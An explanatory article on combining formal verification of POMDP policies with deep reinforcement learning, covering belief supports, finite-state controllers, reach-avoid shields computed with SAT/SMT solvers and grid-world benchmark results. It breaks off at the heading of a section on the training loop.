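# Combining formal verification of POMDP policies with deep reinforcement learning

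## Acting on incomplete information, and what verification can prove about it

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose actions without seeing the full state of its world. A typical example is a robot with a map of an office building and short-range sensors. Many corridors look the same and the robot's wheels slip, so it has to work out where it is from what it has done and seen so far. The model comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out its connection to artificial intelligence and is still the usual starting point.

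Deep reinforcement learning and formal verification both offer tools for such problems. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. It works on very large models but provides no proof about the behavior it produces. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. The proof covers every possible run of the model, but the computation soon becomes too large as the model grows. Researchers have combined the two in several ways that all use the same few definitions.

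### The model, the belief and its support

A finite POMDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each step. The agent receives an observation $z$ from a finite set $Z$ and does not see the state itself. In the version of Kaelbling and colleagues, the observation is random and depends on the action and the resulting state. The verification literature often gives each state one fixed observation, $O(s)=z$. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) note in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that this loses no generality, because a polynomial-size translation turns random observations into fixed ones.

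To illustrate the definitions with an invented example, suppose an agent moves through a corridor of five cells in a row. Cells 1 to 4 look the same to it, cell 5 is a trap, and an exit lies above cells 2, 3 and 4. The agent recognizes the trap and the exit on arrival and never leaves either. It knows that it starts in cell 1, and it has two actions. "Right" moves it one cell with probability 0.9 and two cells with probability 0.1, except that from cell 4 the agent always ends up in the trap. "Up" takes it to the exit from cell 2, 3 or 4 and does nothing in cell 1.

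An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does badly here. If it always goes up, it stays in cell 1 forever, and if it always goes right, it ends in the trap. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that randomness helps such agents, and here an agent that goes right with probability 0.1 and up otherwise gets out with probability 0.996. But no probability of going right removes the risk altogether, because the agent must sometimes go right to leave cell 1, and it cannot tell cell 1 from cell 4.

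What the agent lacks is memory. The most complete useful memory is the belief, the probability distribution over states that follows from its past actions and observations. When an agent with belief $b$ takes action $a$ and then observes $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{[O(s')=z]\;\sum_{s} b(s)\,T(s' \mid s,a)}{P(z \mid b,a)}$$

The sum uses the old belief and the transition probabilities to calculate the probability of reaching state $s'$. The bracket equals 1 if $s'$ produces the observation $z$ and 0 otherwise, so it rules out every state inconsistent with $z$. The denominator is the total probability of observing $z$, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

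In the corridor, one move right from cell 1 puts the agent in cell 2 with probability 0.9 and in cell 3 with probability 0.1. A second move right puts it in cell 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, in cell 4 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and in the trap with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the agent has not hit the trap, the trap's probability becomes 0 and the other two are divided by 0.99.

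| Moves right so far | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Belief support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {1} |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | {2, 3} |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.182 | {3, 4} |

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has it, more details about the past would add no information about the current state. They also stress that the model does not separate acting from gathering information. For example, an agent unsure whether it is in cell 1 or cell 2 can try "up". It will either leave or learn that it was in cell 1.

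The last column of the table shows the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. Updating the support takes much less knowledge than updating the belief, because the support depends only on which transitions are possible. If "right" moved the agent one cell with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.4, the belief after two moves would shift to about 0.43 on cell 3 and 0.57 on cell 4, but the support would still be {3, 4}.

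### Controllers with finite memory

A policy is a rule that chooses actions from the history of observations and actions. A policy that stores the belief needs a memory with infinitely many possible values, whereas a finite-state controller (FSC) has a finite set $N$ of memory nodes. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the FSC starts in a node $n_0$. In node $n$ with observation $z$, it draws an action from the distribution $\delta(\cdot \mid n,z)$ and its next node from $\eta(\cdot \mid n,z)$.

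Two nodes are enough for the corridor. In $n_0$ the controller goes right and switches to $n_1$, and in $n_1$ it goes up.

Once a controller runs in a POMDP, no choices remain open. The result is the induced Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state by fixed probabilities. Its states are pairs $\langle s,n\rangle$ of a state of the world and a memory node, and with $z=O(s)$ its transitions are

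$$T^{\pi}(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle) = \Bigl(\sum_{a\in A} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\delta(a \mid n,z)\Bigr)\cdot\eta(n' \mid n,z).$$

The sum is the chance that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$, averaged over the actions the controller might take. The last factor is the chance that the controller's memory moves from $n$ to $n'$. For the two-node controller, the chain goes from $\langle 1,n_0\rangle$ to $\langle 2,n_1\rangle$ with probability 0.9 and to $\langle 3,n_1\rangle$ with probability 0.1. From either pair, it then goes to the exit with probability 1. The chain cannot reach any pair that contains the trap.

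The chain has at most $|S|\cdot|N|$ states, so its expected reward is a matter of linear algebra. Each pair contributes one equation, which sets its value equal to its immediate expected reward plus the average value of its successors:

$$V(\langle s,n\rangle) = R^{\pi}(\langle s,n\rangle) + \sum_{\langle s',n'\rangle} T^{\pi}(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle)\,V(\langle s',n'\rangle)$$

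Here $R^{\pi}$ is the reward averaged over the controller's actions. The solution at the starting pair is the controller's verified value, computed from the model without sampling error.

### Model checking and the reach-avoid specification

Model checking uses an algorithm to compute whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a formally stated property. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the probabilistic branch to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove that randomized algorithms were correct. The user writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the agent eventually reaches the exit and never enters the trap". PRISM and Storm are two mature model-checking tools.

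Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe the usual workflow. The tool expands a compact description into an explicit Markov model, simplifies that model, and solves a system of equations. It returns a yes or no, or a probability up to a guaranteed precision. Size becomes a problem during the expansion. The full version of their running example, a cooperative board game for small children, already has around 22,500 states. Much larger models can be analysed when they have a regular structure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose Markov chains had more than 10 billion states.

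Much of the work on safe agents in POMDPs uses reach-avoid specifications, which require the agent to reach a set of goal states with probability one and a set of bad states with probability zero. Probability one, or "almost surely", is slightly weaker than certainty. If "up" worked only half the time in the corridor, it could conceivably fail forever, but the probability of that would be zero, so an agent that kept trying would still satisfy the specification.

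The two-node controller satisfies the reach-avoid specification for the corridor. A three-node controller that goes right twice before it goes up violates it because it ends in the trap with probability 0.01. A model checker computes this probability directly, whereas a tester who ran 100 simulated episodes would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure.

All such results apply to the model, not to the actual system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about formal methods in general. If a real robot could slide four cells on a wet floor, the two-node controller would sometimes land it in the trap, even though the proof about the model would still be correct.

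### Why finding a good policy is so much harder than checking one

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a given strategy, from synthesis, which finds one. Verifying a finite-state controller in a POMDP means solving linear equations, but synthesizing one is harder.

In a fully observable Markov decision process (MDP), where the agent sees the state, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the highest achievable probability of reaching a target. In a POMDP the same question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) draws this contrast and adds that even approximating the probability is undecidable. Finding a policy with the highest expected reward over an infinite horizon is also undecidable, even when the whole model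 is known. One reason is that the best policy may need unlimited memory, so a search through ever larger controllers has no natural place to stop.

The reach-avoid specification is easier because it concerns only probabilities of exactly zero and one. If a policy fails with probability zero from some belief, it fails with probability zero from every state in that belief's support, and therefore from any other belief with the same support. The exact probabilities in the belief don't matter. A model with $|S|$ states has infinitely many beliefs but fewer than $2^{|S|}$ belief supports, so an algorithm can work through them all.

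That set may still be very large. Deciding whether some policy satisfies a reach-avoid specification is EXPTIME-complete, so the problem can be solved in time exponential in the size of the model, but no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that exponential memory is sufficient for such policies and, in the worst case, necessary.

Small changes to the question make it undecidable again. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) summarizes known results for parity objectives, a general class of temporal properties that includes reachability. For these objectives, it is undecidable whether policies can bring the success probability arbitrarily close to one. The memoryless agent in the corridor, for example, can bring its chance of escape arbitrarily close to one by going right more and more rarely, but the chance never equals one. The same paper proves that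 the question is decidable in exponential time for a subclass called "revealing" POMDPs.

Another remedy is to limit the controller's memory. Whether some policy satisfies a parity objective with probability one is undecidable in general, but *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) showed that the problem is EXPTIME-complete when restricted to finite-memory policies. In practice, one can go further and fix the number of memory nodes in advance. The controller's action and memory probabilities are then unknowns in a Markov chain, and the task is to find values that make the chain meet the specification. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) proved that this search is exactly as hard as the general problem of choosing parameters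 for such chains. The paper's methods produce controllers that are correct by construction, but the user must first guess a suitable memory size, and the space of possible controllers grows quickly with that size.

### How deep reinforcement learning trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by acting in an environment, often a simulator, and receiving an observation and a reward after each action. Over many episodes, it adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to represent the policy, or the estimates used to choose actions. The network can generalize from one situation to similar ones, so the method doesn't need a list of every state or belief.

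*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes value-based methods as estimating the long-term reward expected from a state, or from an action in a state, and deriving the policy from those estimates. Q-learning, the best-known example, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where the factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network.

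Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its actions from these probabilities. Training then makes actions that led to high reward more probable and others less probable. Each update moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction of $G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, averaged over many steps, where $h_t$ is the information the policy acts on and $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Hudák and colleagues use, is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

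*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), an older paper that has only recently appeared online, argues that gradient methods suit partial observability better than value-based methods, because value-based methods may fail to converge and because people often know how to act without being able to compute the value of acting. It also reports the common view that gradient estimates are too noisy. Both kinds of method still face the same basic difficulty. A network that sees only "corridor" has to give "right" the same value, or the same probability, in cells 1 and 4.

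The standard way to handle incomplete information in deep reinforcement learning is to use a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of real numbers $h_t$, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each observation, $h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},z_t)$. A second part of the network turns this vector into action probabilities or values. Common designs such as the gated recurrent unit (GRU) contain learned gates that control how much of the old vector is kept at each update. A policy of this form is called a recurrent policy.

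*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) found that a carefully designed implementation of recurrent policies beat methods specialized for particular kinds of POMDP in 18 of 21 environments. Recurrent policies had long been thought inferior to those methods. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) found that memory made little difference when agents saw the patient's full state, but agents with memory did far better when they saw only part of it.

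It is only partly clear how the hidden vector relates to the belief. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose memory update is linear. Such a network cannot copy the belief update in general, because that update is not linear. The paper proves that the network can reproduce the logarithm of the belief, up to rescaling, if every action only permutes the states. If the transitions are random to a small degree $\varepsilon$, a linear memory can still identify the true state with an error rate that shrinks like $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Both constructions use one number per state.

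A more recent result suggests that memory can work without resembling a belief. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the rest. This cut the number of trainable parameters by 47 to 70 percent, and the agents still performed about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks. The recurrent part could not have learned Bayes' rule because it was never trained, but it keeps traces of the history, and the trained layers extract the useful information from them.

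Reading a recurrent policy's memory is not a reliable way to verify it, because nothing guarantees that the numbers in the vector stand for probabilities of states. The construction of the induced Markov chain also fails, because it pairs each state with each memory value, and every new history may produce a new vector. Hudák and colleagues conclude that computing the exact value of a recurrent policy is generally intractable, which leaves simulation as the way to estimate it.

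Training is also dangerous, because the agent learns by trial and error. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties for unsafe actions do not solve this problem, because the agent may still take such actions while exploring and even after training.

### Two places where verification can attach

One place to apply verification is just before each action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) run a program beside the learner that tracks the belief support. A shield uses this support to block any action after which the reach-avoid specification might no longer be achievable. In the corridor, the support after one move right is {2, 3}, so the shield would block "right", because a slip from cell 3 ends in the trap. The shield doesn't make the network easier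 to interpret, but it keeps the agent out of the bad states from the first training episode on, provided that the model has the right transitions, whose probabilities need not be known.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of shielding a reinforcement learner. It used fully observable models and computed the shield from a safety specification and a coarse abstraction of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

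Verification can also come after training. Hudák and colleagues let the network learn without restriction, build a finite-state controller that imitates it, and use Storm to compute the value of the induced Markov chain. Unlike a shield for reach-avoid specifications, this gives guarantees about rewards and probabilities of any size, but it requires the exact transition probabilities. The guarantees apply only to the controller, not to the network, which may behave differently and whose actions during training were not checked.

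## Computing a shield from the graph of the model

Carr and colleagues compute their shields with an algorithm that Junges and colleagues built on top of the model checker Storm. Before any training, the algorithm takes a POMDP and a reach-avoid specification and computes a set of belief supports from which the agent can still satisfy the specification. The shield then keeps the agent inside that set.

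### The belief-support MDP

Let $\mathrm{post}_s(a)$ be the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$, that is, all $s'$ with $T(s' \mid s,a)>0$. If an agent with belief support $b$ takes action $a$ and observes $z$, its new support is

$$b' = \Bigl\{\, s' \in \bigcup_{s\in b}\mathrm{post}_s(a) \;:\; O(s')=z \,\Bigr\}.$$

This is the belief update without the probabilities. In the belief-support MDP, each support is a single state. An action leads from $b$ to one new support for each possible observation. The process is fully observable because an agent that remembers its actions and observations can compute its current support. A support is bad if it contains at least one bad state, and a goal if it contains only goal states. The corridor has 17 supports: the 15 nonempty subsets of cells 1 to 4, the trap and the exit.

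The definition does not fix the probabilities of these transitions, but any positive values give the same answer, because it depends only on the graph of possible transitions. Suppose an agent follows a fixed rule in a finite process, and every state it can reach has a path to the goal under that rule. Then there are a number of steps $n$ and a probability $p>0$ such that, from each of those states, the agent reaches the goal within $n$ steps with probability at least $p$. The probability that it has not arrived after $kn$ steps is at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Other positive transition probabilities would change $p$, and so the waiting time, but the limit would still be zero. If the agent can reach a state with no path to the goal, it fails with positive probability for any positive transition probabilities.

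Ignoring the probabilities is different from treating chance as an opponent. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) contrasts almost-sure reachability with contingent planning, which requires every possible path to reach the goal. In the version of the corridor where "up" works only half the time, an opponent could make "up" fail forever, so no contingent plan exists. The reach-avoid specification is still achievable.

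The simplification depends on requiring success with probability one. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) uses the belief-support MDP for goals in linear temporal logic, such as visiting a place infinitely often. For such goals, it is undecidable whether any policy succeeds with probability above zero, but whether one succeeds with probability one still depends only on the belief support.

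### Winning regions and shields

A belief support is winning if some policy satisfies the specification from it. A winning region is a set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains all winning supports. One policy can satisfy the specification from every support in a winning region, because the agent knows its current support and can follow a policy that wins from there.

Every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning, since a policy that wins from every state in a set wins from every state in a subset. A program therefore needs to store only the largest winning supports. But the union of two winning supports may not be winning. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, one action wins from either of two states and a different action wins from a third, so an agent that cannot tell the three states apart has no action that wins from all of them.

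Zhou and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for agents outside the region. If a belief gives probability 0.8 to the states of some winning support, an agent that follows the policy for that support succeeds with at least that probability. In their small test model, their planner certified a probability of exactly 0.8. An older method, which counted each state separately, computed a probability of 1 and produced a policy that never succeeded. The bound can also be worthless. In a task of reaching a goal while avoiding traps, the certified probability fell from 0.334 on a grid 50 cells wide to 0.000 on one 120 cells wide, where the planner would have needed more simulations and a deeper search.

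A region is useful for a shield only if the agent can stay inside it. Junges and colleagues call a set $W$ of supports deadlock-free if every support in $W$ has at least one action whose possible successors all lie in $W$. They call $W$ productive if, in addition, every support in it has a finite path to a goal support along which the agent never risks leaving $W$. In the corridor, the set that contains only the support $\{1\}$ is deadlock-free, because "up" keeps the agent where it is. It is not productive, because the agent cannot reach the exit without leaving the set.

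The shield for a productive winning region $W$ allows, in each support $b$, the actions

$$\nu(b) = \{\, a \;:\; \text{every successor of } b \text{ under } a \text{ lies in } W \,\}.$$

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) stores only the winning region instead of writing out this table. When the agent considers an action, the program computes the supports that could result and checks whether the region contains them.

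### The shield for the corridor

All 15 supports made up of cells 1 to 4 are winning. Even an agent that does not know which of the four cells it is in can go up. If it was in cell 2, 3 or 4, it is out. If it still sees the corridor, it must be in cell 1, so it goes right, which puts it in cell 2 or 3, and then goes up again.

The shield allows "up" in every support, because it leads only to the exit or to $\{1\}$. It allows "right" only in $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$, because every other support contains cell 3, where a slip ends in the trap, or cell 4, where every move right does.

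After one move right from cell 1, a second move right would end in the trap only 1 time in 100. The shield still blocks it, and would do so even if the risk were one in a billion. The computation never used the probabilities, so the shield cannot weigh a small risk against a large reward.

An agent that chooses "up" or "right" with equal probability ends in the trap about 16 percent of the time without the shield. With the shield, it always gets out, taking three steps on average.

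### Why the agent must be fair

The shield cannot force the agent to reach the goal. For example, it allows "up" in $\{1\}$, and an agent that repeats "up" forever satisfies the avoid part of the specification but never the reach part.

Junges and colleagues close this gap by assuming that the agent's policy is fair, meaning that whenever it meets a belief support infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action there infinitely often. They prove that a fair policy that takes only allowed actions satisfies the whole reach-avoid specification from any support in the region. The proof uses the fact that an agent in a finite Markov chain eventually settles, with probability one, in a set of situations that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. Because the region is productive, a path of allowed actions leads from each of these situations to the goal. A fair policy keeps trying all the allowed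 actions, so it eventually follows that path, and the agent can therefore settle only at the goal.

Policies that choose at random are usually fair, and Junges and colleagues remark that most policies in reinforcement learning are of this kind. Carr and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes every allowed action with positive probability. Such a policy is fair if the probabilities stay above some fixed minimum, but it may not be if they shrink too fast. For example, an agent in cell 1 might go right with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. It then stays in cell 1 forever with probability 0.29, even though "right" always has a positive probability. A trained agent that always takes the action it rates highest isn't fair either, and it may well be the one that repeats "up".

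The theorem also sets no limit on the number of steps. An agent in cell 1 that goes right with probability 0.01 needs 101 steps on average to get out. In Evade, one of the benchmarks described below, Carr and colleagues found that an agent that chose at random among the actions the shield allowed reached the goal in only about 8 percent of episodes, although the theorem applies to this agent. If a specification only requires avoiding bad states, a deadlock-free region is enough, and the agent does not need to be fair.

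### Searching for a policy with a SAT solver

Building the belief-support MDP and analyzing it with standard graph algorithms yields the maximal winning region, but just 30 states with the same observation can give this MDP more than a billion supports.

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies avoided building it. They observed that simple policies are often good enough, so they searched for a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the latest observation alone. Deciding whether a winning memoryless policy exists is NP-complete, which is hard but believed to be easier than the EXPTIME-complete general problem. The problem also suits SAT solvers, programs that search for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true.

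The formula uses three groups of variables:

- $A_{z,a}$ is true if the policy may take action $a$ after observation $z$.
- $C_s$ is true if the agent may get to state $s$.
- $P_{s,j}$ is true if the policy leaves open a path from $s$ to the goal of at most $j$ steps.

Its conditions describe what a winning policy looks like. The policy has at least one action for every observation. $C_s$ is true for every state in which the agent might start and false for every bad state. The reached states must be closed under the policy's own actions:

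$$C_s \wedge A_{O(s),a} \;\rightarrow\; C_{s'} \qquad \text{for every } s'\in\mathrm{post}_s(a).$$

Finally, every reached state needs a path to the goal of at most $k$ steps, so $C_s$ implies $P_{s,k}$. $P_{s,0}$ holds only for goal states, and $P_{s,j}$ holds if some permitted action can lead from $s$ to a state $s'$ where $P_{s',j-1}$ holds. The formula doesn't include the policy's action probabilities because, by the same argument as before, any positive probabilities for the permitted actions work.

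Some problems, such as the corridor, need memory. One can add it by copying each state once per memory node and then searching for a memoryless policy in the enlarged model. Chatterjee and colleagues solved eight of nine hallway mazes whose robots needed two memory nodes, each within 30 minutes, the largest of which had 39,273 states. A program that built the belief-support MDP explicitly solved only the smallest maze, which had 3,573 states.

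This "one-shot" method has several drawbacks for building a shield. The user must guess the number of memory nodes and the path length $k$ in advance, and the formula grows with both. The method also produces only one policy, for one starting point. A shield made from that policy would force the agent to follow it, so the agent would have little left to learn.

### Adding solved cases as shortcuts

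Junges and colleagues run the search many times and let each search build on the earlier ones. They illustrate this with a small maze in which the agent observes only which directions have a neighboring cell. Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 (bad) | | 10 (goal) | | 11 (bad) |

An agent that starts in cell 1 or cell 5 needs no memory. It leaves the corner along the top row. Cells 2 and 4 look the same, so in either cell it goes east or west at random. Once it reaches cell 3, it goes south twice.

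Now suppose the agent starts in cell 6 or cell 8 and doesn't know which. It has to go north, because south is bad in both cases. To reach the goal, it must later go south from cell 7. But cells 6, 7 and 8 all have neighbors to the north and south only, so a memoryless policy cannot treat them differently and therefore cannot win.

But the first search has already found a policy that wins from cells 1 and 5. The algorithm adds this policy to the model as a new action, called a shortcut. The shortcut leads straight to the goal from states where the known policy wins, and to a bad state from all others. In the enlarged model, a memoryless policy wins from cells 6 and 8 by going north and then taking the shortcut. In the original model, this policy requires memory, because the agent goes north when it first sees a north-south passage and south when it sees one later. The solver finds it without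 searching for policies with memory, and no one has to specify how much memory the agent needs. Shortcuts don't change the maximal winning region, because each one stands for a policy the agent could already follow.

In the maze, the agent can see that it has reached a corner and that the shortcut is now safe. In the corridor, the agent sees the same thing after moving right from cell 1 as it did before, so a memoryless policy that goes right the first time goes right again. Junges and colleagues therefore let a policy take one ordinary action and then switch to a stored policy. A variable $F_z$ is true if the policy does this after observation $z$. In that case, the chosen stored policy must win from every state that the one action can reach.

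With this addition, the algorithm can solve the corridor in three rounds:

1. "Up" wins from $\{2,3,4\}$, and therefore from all seven of its nonempty subsets.
2. "Right, then switch to the first policy" wins from $\{1,2\}$, because the move ends in cell 2, 3 or 4. This adds $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$.
3. "Up, then switch to the second policy" wins from $\{1,2,3,4\}$, because an agent that is still in the corridor is in cell 1. This adds all the remaining supports.

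In each round, the formula requires the new policy to win from some support outside the stored region. The algorithm stops when the solver finds no such policy.

Junges and colleagues also removed the path length $k$ by giving each state a real-valued rank $R_s$. Every reached state outside the goal must either have a permitted action that can lead to a state of lower rank or switch to a stored policy. Ranks cannot fall forever in a finite model, so following them downward must lead to the goal or to a policy already known to reach it. The size of the formula no longer depends on the path length. Because the formula now compares numbers, solving it requires an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to statements about arithmetic.

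Other refinements save time. Once the solver has found a policy, the algorithm fixes the relevant action choices and has the solver search for more states from which they also win. Most of the formula stays in the solver's memory between rounds. Before and between searches, fast graph algorithms remove states from which even an agent that could see the full state could not be sure of avoiding the bad states. They also add supports from which an action leads directly into the known winning region.

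### Sound but not complete

The method is sound, meaning that every support it adds is winning. Each one comes with a policy made of ordinary actions and policies from earlier rounds. The set is a productive winning region after every round, so the user can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a correct shield.

The algorithm isn't complete, because it may never find some supports in the maximal region. It builds its region from below and stops when no policy of its limited form adds anything. A support outside that region may still be winning under a policy that needs more memory than one action followed by a stored policy. To rule that out, the algorithm would have to show that none of a doubly exponential number of policies works. Copying the states to add memory makes the algorithm complete in principle, but causes the exponential growth that the algorithm was meant to avoid.

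The shield stays safe when a winning support is missing, but it becomes stricter, because it blocks actions that lead to supports not known to be winning. This is a serious problem only if the missing support is the agent's initial one. For example, if the algorithm stopped after the first round in the corridor, it would produce no shield for an agent in cell 1.

### Tests on six grid worlds

Junges and colleagues tested the algorithm on six kinds of problem, all set on square grids. In three of them the agent deals with other moving robots:

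- **Evade:** the agent must reach a destination without being caught by a faster robot. It sees only a short distance, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving.
- **Avoid:** the agent must get past patrols that follow fixed routes at uncertain speed.
- **Intercept:** the agent must meet another robot before it leaves through one of two exits. Besides its immediate surroundings, the agent can see a corridor in the middle of the grid.

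In the other three the difficulty lies in the terrain or in the agent's own condition:

- **Rocks:** the grid holds two rocks, each either valuable or dangerous. The agent has to find out which from an adjacent cell, collect a valuable one and deliver it.
- **Refuel:** a rover crosses the grid from corner to corner around an obstacle, with noisy readings of its position and battery. It must recharge on the way.
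- **Obstacle:** the agent crosses a field of fixed traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it. It notices only whether it has hit a trap or found the exit, much like the agent in the corridor.

The experiments used one laptop core, with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory per run. In the table, the first number after each name is the grid width. The second is the battery capacity in Refuel and the range of vision in Evade, Avoid and Intercept. Times are in seconds.

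| Problem | States | Belief supports | Supports in region found | Time for region | Time to first winning policy | One-shot, best settings | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks 4 | 331 | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | 19 | 17 | 120 | 400 |
| Rocks 6 | 816 | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | 753 | 226 | no result | out of time |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 270 | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | $1.2\times10^{11}$ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 219 |
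| Refuel 7, 7 | 302 | $7.4\times10^{19}$ | $2.1\times10^{8}$ | 3 | 2 | <1 | out of memory |
| Evade 6, 2 | 4,232 | $1.1\times10^{8}$ | $1.0\times10^{8}$ | 142 | 49 | 12 | out of time |
| Evade 7, 2 | 8,108 | $4.4\times10^{11}$ | $4.2\times10^{11}$ | 613 | 576 | 270 | out of time |
| Avoid 6, 3 | 5,976 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | 167 | 10 | 22 | out of time |
| Avoid 7, 4 | 13,021 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 745 | 40 | 53 | out of time |
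| Intercept 7, 1 | 4,705 | $6.4\times10^{10}$ | $9.2\times10^{4}$ | 116 | 11 | 8 | out of time |
| Intercept 7, 2 | 4,705 | $2.7\times10^{9}$ | $2.9\times10^{4}$ | 86 | 2 | 1 | out of time |
| Obstacle 6 | 37 | $1.1\times10^{9}$ | $4.1\times10^{7}$ | 2 | <1 | 1 | 6 |
| Obstacle 8 | 65 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | $3.8\times10^{14}$ | 30 | <1 | 195 | out of memory |

On all twelve problems, the algorithm ran until it could add nothing more, which took between 2 and 753 seconds. The number of states does not predict the running time well. Rocks 6 has 816 states and took about as long as Avoid 7, 4, which has 13,021. Rocks 6 needed 284 rounds and 13,650 calls to the solver. Avoid 7, 4 needed only 4 rounds and 1,027 calls, but each call involved a much bigger formula.

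The one-shot method's best settings came from a manual search for the smallest workable memory and path length, and the table leaves out the search time. Even so, the new algorithm found its first winning policy sooner on six of the twelve problems, tied on one and was slower on five, including both versions of Evade, where a memoryless policy is enough. A fairer test fixed the one-shot settings in advance at two memory nodes and paths of up to 30 steps. The one-shot method then solved only the Refuel and Intercept problems. It ran out of time on six others, and the two Obstacle problems have no winning policy with those settings.

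When computing a shield, it is worthwhile to continue the computation after finding the first winning policy. In Avoid 7, 4, stopping at that point gives a region of $6.9\times10^{10}$ supports after 40 seconds, and continuing to the end makes the region about four million times larger. When Junges and colleagues had agents move at random under both kinds of shield, the agents had visibly more freedom to move with the larger regions.

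The last column gives the results of running the model checker Storm directly on the belief-support MDP. Junges and colleagues described the MDP with one true-or-false variable for each state of the POMDP, and Storm stored it as a decision diagram, which represents large sets compactly when they have a regular structure. This approach is certain to find the maximal winning region, but it finished on only three problems because the decision diagram did not prevent the exponential growth.

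Junges and colleagues report that the regions their algorithm found coincided with the maximal ones on these benchmarks. Model checking can confirm this only for the three problems it finished. In the larger Rocks and Avoid problems, the region contains nearly all the supports, so it cannot be missing a large share of them. For Refuel 7, 7, Intercept and Obstacle 8, the figures in the table don't show whether a large share is missing.

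The good results on models with up to 13,021 states also don't extend far beyond those models. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) tests shield computation on larger versions of four of the six problems. The computation time for Obstacle rose from 18 seconds on a grid 8 cells wide to 598 seconds at 10 cells and 6,314 seconds at 16. At 20 cells, the computation timed out, although the model has only 401 states. This is why the paper splits the model into parts.

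## Training deep reinforcement learning agents behind a shield

A shield computed in advance specifies which actions are allowed for each belief support. To train an agent with it, a program has to track the current support, look up the allowed actions at every step and restrict the learning algorithm to them. Carr and colleagues wrote such a program by connecting the model checker Storm to TF-Agents, a library of deep reinforcement learning algorithms. They used it to train agents on the six grid worlds of Junges and colleagues.

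### The training loop

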